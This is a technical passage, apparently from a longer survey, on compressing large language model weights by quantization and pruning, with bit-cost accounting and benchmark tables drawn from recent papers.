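Rounding each weight separately to an evenly spaced grid takes 0.255 bits per weight more than the theoretical minimum at high rates, even with the best entropy coding. With a fixed two-bit code, the gap is about 0.46 bits per weight, because the best four values for a bell curve leave a squared error of 11.7% of the variance, compared with a theoretical minimum of 6.25%.

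Vector quantization recovers part of this by storing one index for several weights at once. The index points into a codebook, a list of vectors that the decoder also has. For two weights, a plain grid divides the plane into squares. Dividing it into hexagons, which are closer to circles, lowers the mean squared error by about 4% for the same number of points. The gain can be larger in more dimensions. QuIP#, a method from 2024, uses the E8 lattice, a regular arrangement of points in eight dimensions, which lowers the error by 14%, equivalent to saving 0.11 bits per weight. At two bits per weight, it stores one 16-bit index for every eight weights.

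AQLM, another method from 2024, learns its codebooks from the network. In the 1x16 version, a 16-bit index selects one of 65,536 vectors, each with eight numbers. In the 2x8 version, two 8-bit indices each select a vector from a separate codebook of 256, and the decoder adds the two vectors. Both versions use two bits per weight for indices, plus the space for the codebooks. The large codebook takes 65,536 × 8 × 16 bits, or about 8.4 million. If every matrix has its own, that adds half a bit per weight for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and less for larger ones. The two small codebooks add only 0.004 bits per weight.

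Such lists soon become impractical for longer vectors, since 16 weights at two bits each would need more than four billion entries. QTIP (also from 2024) avoids the long list by using a trellis code. Its decoder reads the file through a sliding window of, say, 16 bits. For each weight, it moves the window along by two bits and converts the 16 bits in view into a number, using a formula or a small table. Each weight therefore adds only two bits to the file but can take one of 65,536 values. Neighbouring weights share most of their bits, so the encoder cannot choose them independently. It uses dynamic programming to find the sequence of bits that best fits a long run of weights, without trying every sequence.

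*SignRoundV2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects two-bit results for older methods on Llama-2-7B, which averages 64.7% on five tasks at 16 bits. GPTQ scored 41.6%, QuIP# 60.6%, and AQLM 57.6% with small codebooks and 61.9% with a large one. The shape of the codebook probably can't explain the whole 20-point gap between GPTQ and the best AQLM result. The paper's own method uses a plain grid and tunes the scales and the rounding of each weight by gradient descent, one block of layers at a time. It scored 59.0% with groups of 64 weights. On Llama-3-70B it scored 70.9%, slightly above the 70.1% of AQLM with the large codebook. Much of the advantage of AQLM and QuIP# over GPTQ must therefore come from better optimization.

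### What "1-bit" networks really cost

Several methods are presented as reducing each weight to its sign. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, counted all the bits a decoder needs to rebuild the weights under four of these methods. BiLLM, for example, stores a sign for each weight and a second bit that marks which of two groups the weight belongs to, since each group has its own scale. For every 128 weights in a row it also stores seven 16-bit scales and averages, which add 112/128 = 0.875 bits per weight. A second set of signs for the most important columns adds a little more. The table gives the totals, with results on Llama-3-8B and average accuracy on seven tasks.

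| Method | Signs, masks and group labels | 16-bit scales and averages | Total bits per weight | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 16 | 6.14 | 72.5% |
| STBLLM (half the weights removed) | 2.375 | 1.125 | 3.50 | 196.03 | 29.4% |
| HBLLM | 2 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 14.26 | 55.4% |
| BiLLM | 2 | 0.875 | 2.88 | 48.18 | 35.4% |
| ARB-LLM | 2 | 0.51 | 2.51 | 28.97 | 46.2% |
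| AF1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 22.18 | 45.5% |

None of the four older claims holds up. STBLLM, described in its full title as breaking the 1-bit barrier, uses the most bits and has the worst results. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival, AF1, but they list each term of the bit count, so anyone can check it.

AF1 replaces a weight matrix with the product of two matrices that contain only +1 and −1, with scale factors for the rows and columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, one bit per weight leaves room for an inner dimension of 2,028. Each rebuilt weight is then a sum of 2,028 positive or negative terms, which allows many more values than a single sign times a scale. The algorithm fixes the signs first, then tunes only the scales to match the original network's predictions as closely as possible on 128 text samples. It also gives larger inner dimensions to the layers whose compression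 raises the loss most. This reduced the perplexity of Llama-3-8B to 22.18, from 35.84 with equal shares for all layers.

Even this claim holds only for the linear layers. The compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes up 1.56 gigabytes, down from 16.07, which works out to 1.55 bits per parameter. For Qwen3-14B the same calculation gives 1.58. Besides its linear layers, Llama-3.1-8B has two matrices of 128,256 × 4,096 parameters each, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns vectors back into predictions. At 16 bits the pair would take up 2.1 gigabytes, more than the whole compressed file, so the file can hold them only at much lower precision. If they stayed at 16 bits, the "1-bit" network would average about 3 bits per parameter.

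The token matrices also affect every other result for this network. If the linear layers use 4.25 bits and the token matrices use 16, the average is 5.8 bits per parameter. It falls to 4.7 if the token matrices use eight bits. The token matrices raise the average less in large networks, where they hold a smaller share of the parameters. Llama-3.1-70B would average 4.6 bits with 16-bit token matrices and 4.4 with eight-bit ones.

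### Results at four, three, two and one bits

The table shows results from 2026. The bit counts include scales and zero-points but leave out the token matrices. The figure for D2Quant assumes a 16-bit scale and a two-bit zero-point for every 128 weights. Perplexities are for WikiText-2. Accuracies are averages over seven or eight multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks that differ between papers, so only the change within a row is very informative.

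| Claimed bits | Bits with scales | Network | Method | Perplexity | Added loss, bits per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.25 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DASH-Q, Kim and colleagues | 7.22 → 7.55 | 0.06 | 67.8% → 66.9% |
| 3 | 3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DASH-Q, Kim and colleagues | 7.22 → 8.52 | 0.24 | 67.8% → 65.0% |
| 2 | 3.0 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DASH-Q, Kim and colleagues | 7.22 → 16.98 | 1.23 | 67.8% → 56.5% |
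| 2 | 3.0 | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | DASH-Q, Kim and colleagues | 4.14 → 5.51 | 0.41 | 73.0% → 69.7% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Llama-3-8B | AF1, Zhao and colleagues | 6.14 → 8.07 | 0.39 | 72.5% → 67.4% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Qwen3-32B | AF1, Zhao and colleagues | 7.61 → 8.38 | 0.14 | 72.4% → 72.5% |
| 2 | about 2.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | D2Quant, Yan and colleagues | 6.24 → 11.54 | 0.89 | 69.1% → 51.0% |
| 2 | about 2.1 | Qwen3-32B | D2Quant, Yan and colleagues | 7.61 → 9.71 | 0.35 | 72.1% → 64.6% |
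| 1 | 1.0 | Llama-3-8B | AF1, Zhao and colleagues | 6.14 → 22.18 | 1.85 | 72.5% → 45.5% |
| 1 | 1.0 | Qwen3-32B | AF1, Zhao and colleagues | 7.61 → 11.28 | 0.57 | 72.4% → 64.3% |

At four bits the choice of method hardly matters. Kim and colleagues tried seven methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all of them, including RTN, scored between 65.6% and 67.1%. At two bits the same methods ranged from 35.2% to 56.5%. The lowest usable number of bits therefore depends heavily on the method and may still fall a good deal with better methods.

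Some layers need more bits than others. In *SliderQuant*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rounded one layer at a time and found that rounding the first and last layers did the most damage, although they rounded the layers' inputs to four bits along with the weights. Cheng and colleagues single out the down-projection, the matrix at the end of each feed-forward block, as do Yan and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much rounding each layer would raise the loss, then gave the sensitive layers four bits and the others two. At an average of 2.5 bits, Llama-3-8B scored 63.7%, compared with 60.4% when every layer had two.

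### Damage that averages hide

Perplexity doesn't always reveal a large loss of accuracy. At the "3-bit" setting, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a perplexity of 8.33 with GPTQ, slightly better than the 8.52 with DASH-Q, but its average accuracy was 40.4% with GPTQ and 65.0% with DASH-Q. Kim and colleagues attribute GPTQ's low accuracy to its corrections, which they say fit chance correlations in the calibration text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because QuaRot, which makes the same kind of correction after a rotation, scored 64.5%. Perplexity can also improve while accuracy falls. At 2.5 bits, AF1 lowered the perplexity of Gemma-3-12B, a chat model from Google, from 25.20 to 15.88, but its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.4%.

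Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because guessing earns part of the score on multiple-choice tasks. Guessing would average about 36% on the seven tasks that Yan and colleagues used, so Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of its accuracy above guessing when it fell from 69.1% to 51.0%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects and on which guessing scores 25%, the same network fell from 63.3% to 28.9%.

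Scores fall more on tasks with several steps. Zhao and colleagues tested the AF1 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at one bit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its score fell from 83.2% to 44.8%. On HumanEval, which asks for short programs, it fell from 67.1% to 36.7%. Qwen3-14B scored higher but still fell from 94.8% to 64.7% on GSM8K and from 89.6% to 49.8% on HumanEval. At four bits, however, Wang and colleagues report near-lossless results on five hard mathematics and programming tests, using reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

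A method can also look better than it is when it is tested on the same text used to calibrate it. Yan and colleagues calibrated on WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on both WikiText-2 and C4, a collection of web pages. With GPTQ at two bits, the loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose by 1.6 bits per token on WikiText-2 but by 3.7 on C4. The gap was smaller with D2Quant, with increases of 0.9 and 1.5 bits. DASH-Q's perplexities in the table were also measured on the text used for calibration. Zhao and colleagues calibrated AF1 on a different collection, so its perplexities are stronger evidence.

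If moving from encyclopedia articles to web pages makes this much difference, moving to another language could make more. The scores above would not show it, because the tests are almost entirely in English. They could also miss errors that build up over long documents, because the samples used for calibration and perplexity are usually only 2,048 tokens long.

Rounding usually reduces accuracy more in small networks than in large ones. With D2Quant at two bits, average accuracy fell by 11.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 9.9 for Qwen3-14B and 7.5 for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-70B is an exception, as its accuracy fell by 16.9 points and its perplexity tripled. But Cheng and colleagues lost only 4.4 points on the closely related Llama-3-70B at about 2.25 bits, so the larger loss probably comes more from the method than from the network.

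### The upper limit that rounding supports

For language models with eight billion parameters or more, a little over four bits per weight is enough to keep the added loss below 0.1 bits per token and the fall in average accuracy to about one point. Many methods reach this level. With the token matrices at eight bits, the average across the whole network is 4.4 to 4.7 bits per parameter, depending on its size.

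A limit of 2.5 to 3.5 bits is also defensible, but it depends on a few recent methods and a looser standard. WaterSIC, with fine-tuned scale factors, kept the perplexity of Qwen3-8B unchanged at 3.1 bits. At 2.5 bits, AF1 raised the loss of Qwen3-32B by 0.14 bits per token without lowering its average accuracy, but Llama-3-8B lost five points of average accuracy. It is much less certain whether models retain their mathematical ability, programming ability and knowledge of rare facts at this precision.

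Below two bits per weight, the rounded network is no longer a fair substitute for the original. Qwen3-32B, rounded to one bit per weight with AF1, has about 32 billion bits in its weights, a perplexity of 11.28 and an accuracy of 64.3%. Qwen3-8B at 2.5 bits per weight has only about 20 billion bits but does better, with a perplexity of 9.71 and an accuracy of 68.0%. Rounding took more from the larger network than its extra parameters had added, so the figure of one bit per weight measures what a network weaker than the original needs.

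## Training at low precision and the effect of longer training

Rounding the weights of a trained network keeps them close to their original values, but quantization-aware training, which limits precision during training, can produce very different weights.

### Training through the rounding step

Ordinary training cannot adjust rounded weights directly because its updates are usually too small. If a weight can only be −1, 0 or 1 and is now 0, a typical update might add 0.01, which rounds back to 0, so the weight would never change. Quantization-aware training therefore keeps a high-precision copy of each weight, called the master weight, and rounds it each time the network runs. Training updates the master weight, so small changes can accumulate. If the master weight is 0.48, three updates of 0.01 raise it to 0.51, and the rounded weight changes from 0 to 1.

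The updates need a gradient, which raises another problem. A small change in the master weight usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, write it as a substitution:

w ← w + SG(Q(w) − w),

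where w is the master weight, Q(w) is the rounded weight, and SG (stop-gradient) makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it calculates derivatives. The right-hand side has the value Q(w) but the derivative 1. A common refinement, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use in *ParetoQ*, sets the slope to zero for master weights beyond the ends of the grid.

The final description of the network does not include the master weights. Master weights of 0.2 and −0.3 both round to 0, and the trained network behaves the same with either. The difference matters only to someone continuing the training, because it determines how soon the rounded weight will change. A receiver who only runs the network needs the rounded weights, their scales and any parts that stayed at higher precision.

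### Ternary networks

A weight with three possible values needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Files can come close to this, since five such weights have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which fit in one byte at 1.6 bits per weight. Many programs use two bits per weight instead because that format is easier to unpack.

*BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) trained language models from scratch with weights of −1 and +1. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced BitNet b1.58, which adds zero as a third value. This method divides each weight matrix by the average absolute value of its entries, then rounds each entry to −1, 0 or +1. The largest network in the paper's main comparison had 3.9 billion parameters. *When are 1.58 bits enough?* (Nielsen, Galke and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) reports that the same kind of training matches 16- or 32-bit training in several other types of network, including graph networks.

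*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known large release, a network with two billion parameters. The table compares it with networks of similar size. The average covers 16 tests, and the memory figures exclude the token matrices.

| Network | Bits per weight | Memory | Training tokens | Average score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
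| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 1.58 | 0.4 GB | 4 trillion | 54.2 | 53.2% | 58.4% |
| MiniCPM 2B | 16 | 4.8 GB | 1.1 trillion | 42.1 | 51.8% | 4.4% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 16 | 3.2 GB | 11 trillion | 48.7 | 49.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16 | 2.6 GB | 18 trillion | 55.2 | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, rounded with GPTQ | 4 | 0.7 GB | 18 trillion | – | 58.1% | 50.6% |

The ternary network scores clearly higher on average than MiniCPM, which has about as many parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text. MiniCPM's score of 4.4% on GSM8K looks more like a fault in the test than a lack of ability, and it accounts for over three points of the 12-point gap between the averages. Qwen2.5 has fewer parameters than the ternary network and does slightly better on average, and clearly better in knowledge (MMLU) and programming, but it was trained on more than four times as much text. The networks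 differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of precision.

BitNet is closer in total bits to the four-bit Qwen, though it still uses less memory. Ma and colleagues report an average over three tests of 55.0 for BitNet and 52.2 for the four-bit Qwen. BitNet also beat the 16-bit Qwen on two of the three tests, so the choice of tests favoured it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *pQuant*, training networks of several precisions from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. Their design, pQuant, keeps about 5% of the weights at eight bits and the rest at one bit, which averages 1.35 bits. The total in the table applies the stated precision to every parameter.

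| Parameters | Bits per weight | Total bits | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 16 | 4.8 billion | 22.9 | 42.3% |
| 700 million | 16 | 11.2 billion | 16.5 | 44.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 16 | 20.8 billion | 14.4 | 45.4% |
| 1.3 billion (BitNet b1.58) | 1.58 | 2.1 billion | 16.9 | 44.4% |
| 1.3 billion (BitNet) | 1 | 1.3 billion | 21.8 | 42.6% |
| 2.6 billion (pQuant) | 1.35 | 3.5 billion | 13.0 | 47.1% |

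Guessing would score about 36% on these tasks, so all the accuracies are low and perplexity is the more informative measure. At equal parameter counts, ternary weights raised the loss by 0.23 bits per token, and one-bit weights raised it by 0.60. The ternary network did about as well as a 16-bit network with half its parameters, using less than a fifth as many bits. For a given total number of bits, low precision performs much better. The 16-bit network with 300 million parameters has more bits than the ternary network or the larger pQuant network, but much worse perplexity than both.

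The advantage is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The 16-bit networks trained on batches of four million tokens and the others on batches of one million, so the 16-bit networks received fewer updates from the same text. The token matrices also stay at higher precision. Including them, Zhang and colleagues put the ternary network at 0.72 gigabytes, or 4.4 bits per parameter, and its 16-bit counterpart at 2.64 gigabytes.

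### Starting from a trained network

Quantization-aware training can start from a network that has already had ordinary training. Using a network with 125 million parameters, Liu and colleagues tried different ways of splitting 100 billion tokens between ordinary training and training with rounding. For almost every precision they tried, accuracy was highest when ordinary training took about 90% of the tokens.

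Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during the second phase. At three and four bits, the total change was 10 to 20% of the original weights' total size. At two bits and below, it was about 40%, and the networks needed about 30 billion tokens to finish adapting, compared with 10 billion at higher precision. They interpret this as a change from compensating for rounding errors to building new representations. The measurement fits that interpretation but does not prove it, because a coarser grid also forces weights to move further.

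The extra training helps a great deal. With it, Llama-3-8B averaged 71.2% accuracy on five tasks at two bits, 69.0% with ternary weights and 64.1% at one bit, compared with 74.6% at 16 bits. The one-bit version had a perplexity of 9.5, compared with 22.18 for the one-bit result in the previous section, which came from a method that only tunes scales after choosing the signs. Most of the damage at one bit therefore came from the method of finding the weights. Some damage remains even at two bits, where perplexity rose from 6.15 to 8.0, which adds 0.38 bits per token.

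### How many 16-bit parameters a low-precision network is worth

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a formula that trades precision against parameter count. They trained 465 language models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters. Their starting point was a standard scaling law, an equation that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data:

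L = A N^(−α) + B D^(−β) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For a network with rounded weights, they replaced N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N (1 − e^(−P/γ)).

Here P is the number of bits per weight, and γ determines how quickly extra bits stop helping. When P is much larger than γ, the exponential is close to zero and each parameter counts almost in full. Kumar and colleagues obtained γ = 2.67 bits, so a four-bit parameter is worth 1 − e^(−4/2.67), or 0.78 of a full-precision one. Their fit also includes a small offset in the exponent, which would change 0.78 to about 0.70 or 0.84, depending on the offset's sign.

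Maskey and colleagues refitted the formula using networks with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and precisions down to 1.25 bits per weight, counting the scales. The fitted γ was 3.71 when the values a weight could take were evenly spaced, and 3.32 when they were chosen to fit the distribution of the weights. The second method also gave lower loss.

Suppose a network has 10 billion parameters at 2.25 bits each, using the better grid. P/γ is 2.25/3.32 = 0.678, and e^(−0.678) is 0.508, so the effective parameter count is 10 × (1 − 0.508) = 4.92 billion. A 16-bit parameter counts as 0.992 effective parameters, so the network is equivalent to one with 4.92/0.992, or about 4.96 billion, 16-bit parameters. Its weights take up 22.5 billion bits, while those of the equivalent 16-bit network take up 79 billion. The table shows the same calculation for other precisions, and its last column is the bits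 per weight divided by the effective parameters per weight.

| Bits per weight, with scales | Effective parameters per weight | Bits per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| 2.25 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 4.25 | 0.72 | 5.9 |
| 8.25 | 0.92 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 16.1 |

The last column is more useful for the genome anchor because it gives the number of bits that can replace one full-precision parameter without changing the predicted loss. Under this formula, that number never falls below γ. When P is small, 1 − e^(−P/γ) is close to P/γ, and dividing P by it gives roughly γ. A full-precision parameter is therefore worth at least 3.3 bits, no matter how many extremely coarse weights we spread those bits over.

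The results in *pQuant* allow a rough check without the formula. If a 1.58-bit parameter is worth half a 16-bit parameter, it takes 3.2 bits to match one 16-bit parameter. The larger pQuant network did better than a 16-bit network with half its parameters, which lowers the figure to less than 2.7 bits. That is below the supposed minimum, although the difference in batch size may explain part of the gap. A range of about 3 to 4 bits fits the evidence, excluding the token matrices.

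The formula is only one way to describe the data. It explained 82% of the variation in results that Kumar and colleagues had not used for fitting, while a version in which low precision also reduces the effective amount of data explained 84%. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports large deviations from the formula for floating-point weights, particularly at low precision. *QuEST* (2025) estimates a separate multiplier for each precision instead of assuming a curve.

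Researchers also disagree about which precision is best, partly because they are trying to minimize different things. Kumar and colleagues recommend seven to eight bits, but they minimized training computation and rounded the network's intermediate values as well as its weights. *QuEST* also rounds both and finds the best trade-off near four bits. Liu and colleagues rounded only the weights and measured performance against file size. They found that ternary, two-bit and three-bit networks performed about equally well and usually beat one-bit and four-bit networks.

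Maskey and colleagues conclude that the lowest stable precision is best for a given amount of memory. Their formula implies this for any positive γ, because N_eff per bit always falls as P rises, so the fit alone is weak evidence. They also trained three networks that need about the same memory: a 16-bit network with 4 billion parameters, a 4-bit network with 12 billion and a 1-bit network with 31 billion. They report that the 1-bit network did best on tasks that require written answers. This is stronger evidence, but the 1-bit network takes nearly eight times as much computation per token as the 16-bit one.

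### Longer training and the damage from rounding

The number of bits a finished network needs can also depend on how it was trained. Kumar and colleagues trained networks at 16 bits on different amounts of text and rounded them afterwards. The added loss grew with the amount of text and shrank with the size of the network:

added loss = C × D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59),

where C is a constant and P is now the precision after rounding. With N fixed, ten times as much text makes the damage 3.2 times as large. In the most heavily trained small networks, this outweighed the benefit of the extra text, so that training longer made the rounded network worse.

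*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) from Pythia, a family of open research models. Its formula differs, but the damage from rounding again grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens.

Longer training only modestly increases the number of bits needed per parameter. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, removing one bit multiplies the damage by 5.4, so 0.7 extra bits per parameter are enough to offset the effect of training on ten times as much text. The Pythia formula gives about one extra bit, starting from four, but its predictions for very long training have been too pessimistic. It implies that a network with 7 billion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens and rounded to four bits, should lose about 0.58 bits per token. Llama-3-8B was trained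 on more tokens than that, yet its close relative Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost only 0.13 bits per token after simple rounding to about four bits.

Both papers suggest that a network's weights hold more information the longer it trains. Kumar and colleagues write that this may be why the same rounding error destroys more information in a network trained on more data. The Pythia study adds that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones. According to the study, a network first learns what it can through coarse adjustments and only later comes to depend on the less significant digits of its weights.

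Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It usually falls towards zero as training ends, and this can make a network sensitive to rounding regardless of how much text it was trained on. In the Pythia checkpoints, the number of tokens and the stage of the learning-rate schedule change together, so comparing the checkpoints cannot separate the two causes.

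In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tried to separate the effect of longer training from the effect of lowering the learning rate. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before the rate was lowered. The damage from rounding its weights rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. They also trained networks with 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at a different point in each run. After the rate had fallen, the damage was about the same in every run.

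They then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, training on more text again increased the damage. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million. Kumar and colleagues had also found the effect with another schedule, but the rate fell steadily in that one too, and they tested it only on a network with 30 million parameters.

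The curvature of the loss may explain why the learning rate matters. When rounding errors are small, the added loss is roughly half the curvature times the squared error in the weights. If the curvature quadruples, each weight needs one more bit to keep the added loss the same. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the total curvature stayed stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much as the added loss from rounding did.

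The learning rate is the better-supported explanation for most of the effect, because these experiments changed the schedule while holding the amount of text fixed. They do not rule out a smaller effect from the amount of text, since damage still rose with more text in the 70-million-parameter networks and the controlled runs were tiny by current standards. The two explanations also partly overlap. Lowering the learning rate improves the network's predictions, and some of the added sensitivity may come from what the network learns at that stage.

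But sensitivity to rounding does not directly measure what a network has learned. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that training with a higher peak learning rate could give nearly the same loss before rounding and a smaller increase in loss afterwards. Averaging the weights from several points in a run at a constant learning rate also reduced the increase. At full precision, the averaged network had a higher loss than the networks whose learning rate had fallen during training, but at three bits it had a lower loss than any of them.

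If longer training forces information into the fine digits, networks trained without those digits should learn poorly from large amounts of text. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* finds that, at low precision, extra data eventually makes a network worse. But the two-billion-parameter BitNet was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, about the same ratio as Llama-3-8B, and was still competitive with 16-bit networks of its size. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with a 16-bit network trained on the same text, so how much limiting weights to three values hurts performance after such long training is unknown.

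## Removing weights by pruning and low-rank factorization

Quantization stores every weight in a few bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero and stores only the rest, which should take fewer bits in total if many weights hardly matter. Unlike quantization, pruning also needs bits to record which weights remain.

### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest way to prune a network is to remove the weights with the smallest magnitude. On older image classifiers, this often eliminated 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy, after some retraining. The method fails on large language models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed the smallest half of the weights from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

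A small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Optimal Brain Damage, a method that LeCun and colleagues introduced around 1990, therefore estimates how much the loss would rise without each weight. At the end of training the loss has almost no slope, so the curvature rule for rounding errors applies here too, and setting a weight w to zero adds about

½ h w²

to the loss, where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The method calls this quantity the weight's saliency and removes the weights with the lowest values. It ignores interactions between weights, which a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, takes into account.

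Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, a criterion that takes less computation. It scores each weight by |w| × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the weight's input on calibration text. The square of this score is the squared error that removing the weight alone would add to the layer's output. Wanda therefore applies Optimal Brain Damage to each layer's output error instead of the whole network's loss.

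Suppose one weight is 0.5 and multiplies an input of size 1, while another is 0.1 and multiplies an input of size 10. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight, which changes the output by 1. Wanda removes the first, which changes the output by only 0.5. Such cases matter in language models with more than about six billion parameters, where a few inputs are around 100 times larger than typical ones.

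The result also depends on which weights are compared with each other. Wanda ranks the weights within each row of the matrix, so every output keeps the same number of inputs. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26. Ranking weights across the whole layer raised it to 7.95. Magnitude pruning gave 17.29 when it ranked weights across the whole layer and 8.86 when it ranked the weights attached to the same input. Those weights all have the same ‖x‖, so magnitude and Wanda pick the same ones.

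### Repairing the weights that remain

SparseGPT treats pruning as rounding to zero. In each column it sets some weights to zero, corrects for the resulting error as GPTQ does, and leaves the column's other weights unchanged. It chooses which weights to remove 128 columns at a time, using an estimate of the error that would remain after the correction.

In the earlier example, two weights are both 0.4, their inputs each have a mean square of 1, and the product of the inputs averages 0.9. Removing the first weight without adjusting the second gives an output error of 0.4² = 0.16. SparseGPT also raises the second weight by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which lowers the error to 0.03.

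An exact repair would adjust all the remaining weights in a row together. Each row keeps a different set of weights, so a matrix with 4,096 rows would need 4,096 separate matrix inversions. SparseGPT adjusts only the weights to the right of the current column, which lets all rows share one sequence of inverses. It can prune OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU. With this shortcut, the result depends on the order in which weights are processed, and *ROSE* (2026) reports higher accuracy from changing that order.

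The table shows perplexities from Sun and colleagues for LLaMA-7B with half its weights removed. The original network's perplexity is 5.68. The 4:8 pattern keeps four weights in every eight, and the 2:4 pattern keeps two in every four. LoRA, explained below, is a form of retraining that takes little compute.

| Position of the zeros | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Wanda, then LoRA | Wanda, then full retraining |
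|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the row or layer | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 | 6.84 | 5.98 |
| 4:8 | 16.84 | 8.61 | 8.57 | 7.29 | 6.63 |
| 2:4 | 42.13 | 11.00 | 11.53 | 8.24 | 7.02 |

With half the weights removed, Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT, even though it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The trained network therefore already contains a usable network with half the weights. This no longer holds with 70% removed, when Wanda's perplexity was 84.50 and adjusting the remaining weights lowered it only to 29.65.

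Frantar and Alistarh found that larger networks are easier to prune. In their tests, removing half the weights with SparseGPT raised the loss of OPT-2.7B by 0.11 bits per token but slightly lowered that of OPT-175B. LLaMA's loss shows no such trend. Pruning with Wanda raised it by 0.35 bits per token for LLaMA-7B and 0.36 for LLaMA-65B, although the larger network's average accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 66.7%.

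### Scattered zeros, fixed patterns and whole parts

GPUs usually gain little speed from scattered zeros, because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can skip the zeros in a 2:4 pattern, where two of every four consecutive weights are zero, which makes the multiplication up to twice as fast. This pattern harms the network more than removing the smallest half of all the weights, because it removes two weights from every group of four even when more than two of them are large. If the weights follow a bell curve, the 2:4 pattern discards at least 13.2% of the sum of their squares, compared with 7.1% for removing the smallest half overall.

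Structured pruning removes whole parts: an attention head (one of several parallel units that let a token draw on earlier tokens), a channel (one input or output of a layer) or an entire layer. The receiver needs almost no information about which weights were removed, and the smaller network runs faster on any hardware, but the damage is greater than from removing individual weights. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), LLaMA-2-7B with four-bit weights had a perplexity of 14.9 with three layers removed and 18.6 with six. Removing the second three layers shrank the file by only about a tenth, with a penalty of 0.32 bits per token. Going from 4.25 to 3.5 bits per weight in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saved more, with a penalty of 0.18 bits per token.

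### The cost of saying which weights remain

Suppose a fraction s of the weights remain, scattered unpredictably, and each one takes b bits. A network with n weights has about 2^(nH(s)) possible sets of positions, where

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

so identifying the right set takes H(s) bits per original weight. The total is

H(s) + s·b

bits per original weight, plus any scales. The table works this out for four-bit values.

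| Fraction kept | Mask, bits per original weight | Values, bits per original weight | Total | Mask bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.60 | 4.07 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.20 | 2.08 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 4.7 |

Keeping half the weights at four bits takes three bits per original weight, two for the values and one for the mask that records which weights remain. Keeping all the weights at three bits takes the same space. Removing only a tenth of the weights makes the file larger than the unpruned four-bit version. When only a tenth remain, the total falls to about 0.87 bits per original weight, and the mask takes up more than half of that.

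Pruning saves less when each weight is already stored in few bits. Removing half the weights of a two-bit network saves nothing, because the mask takes one bit per original weight, the same amount saved by dropping the values. A ternary network is equivalent to a pruned network whose remaining weights are only signs. If a third of its weights are zero, the formula gives H(2/3) + 2/3 × 1 = 1.58 bits per weight, which equals log₂ 3.

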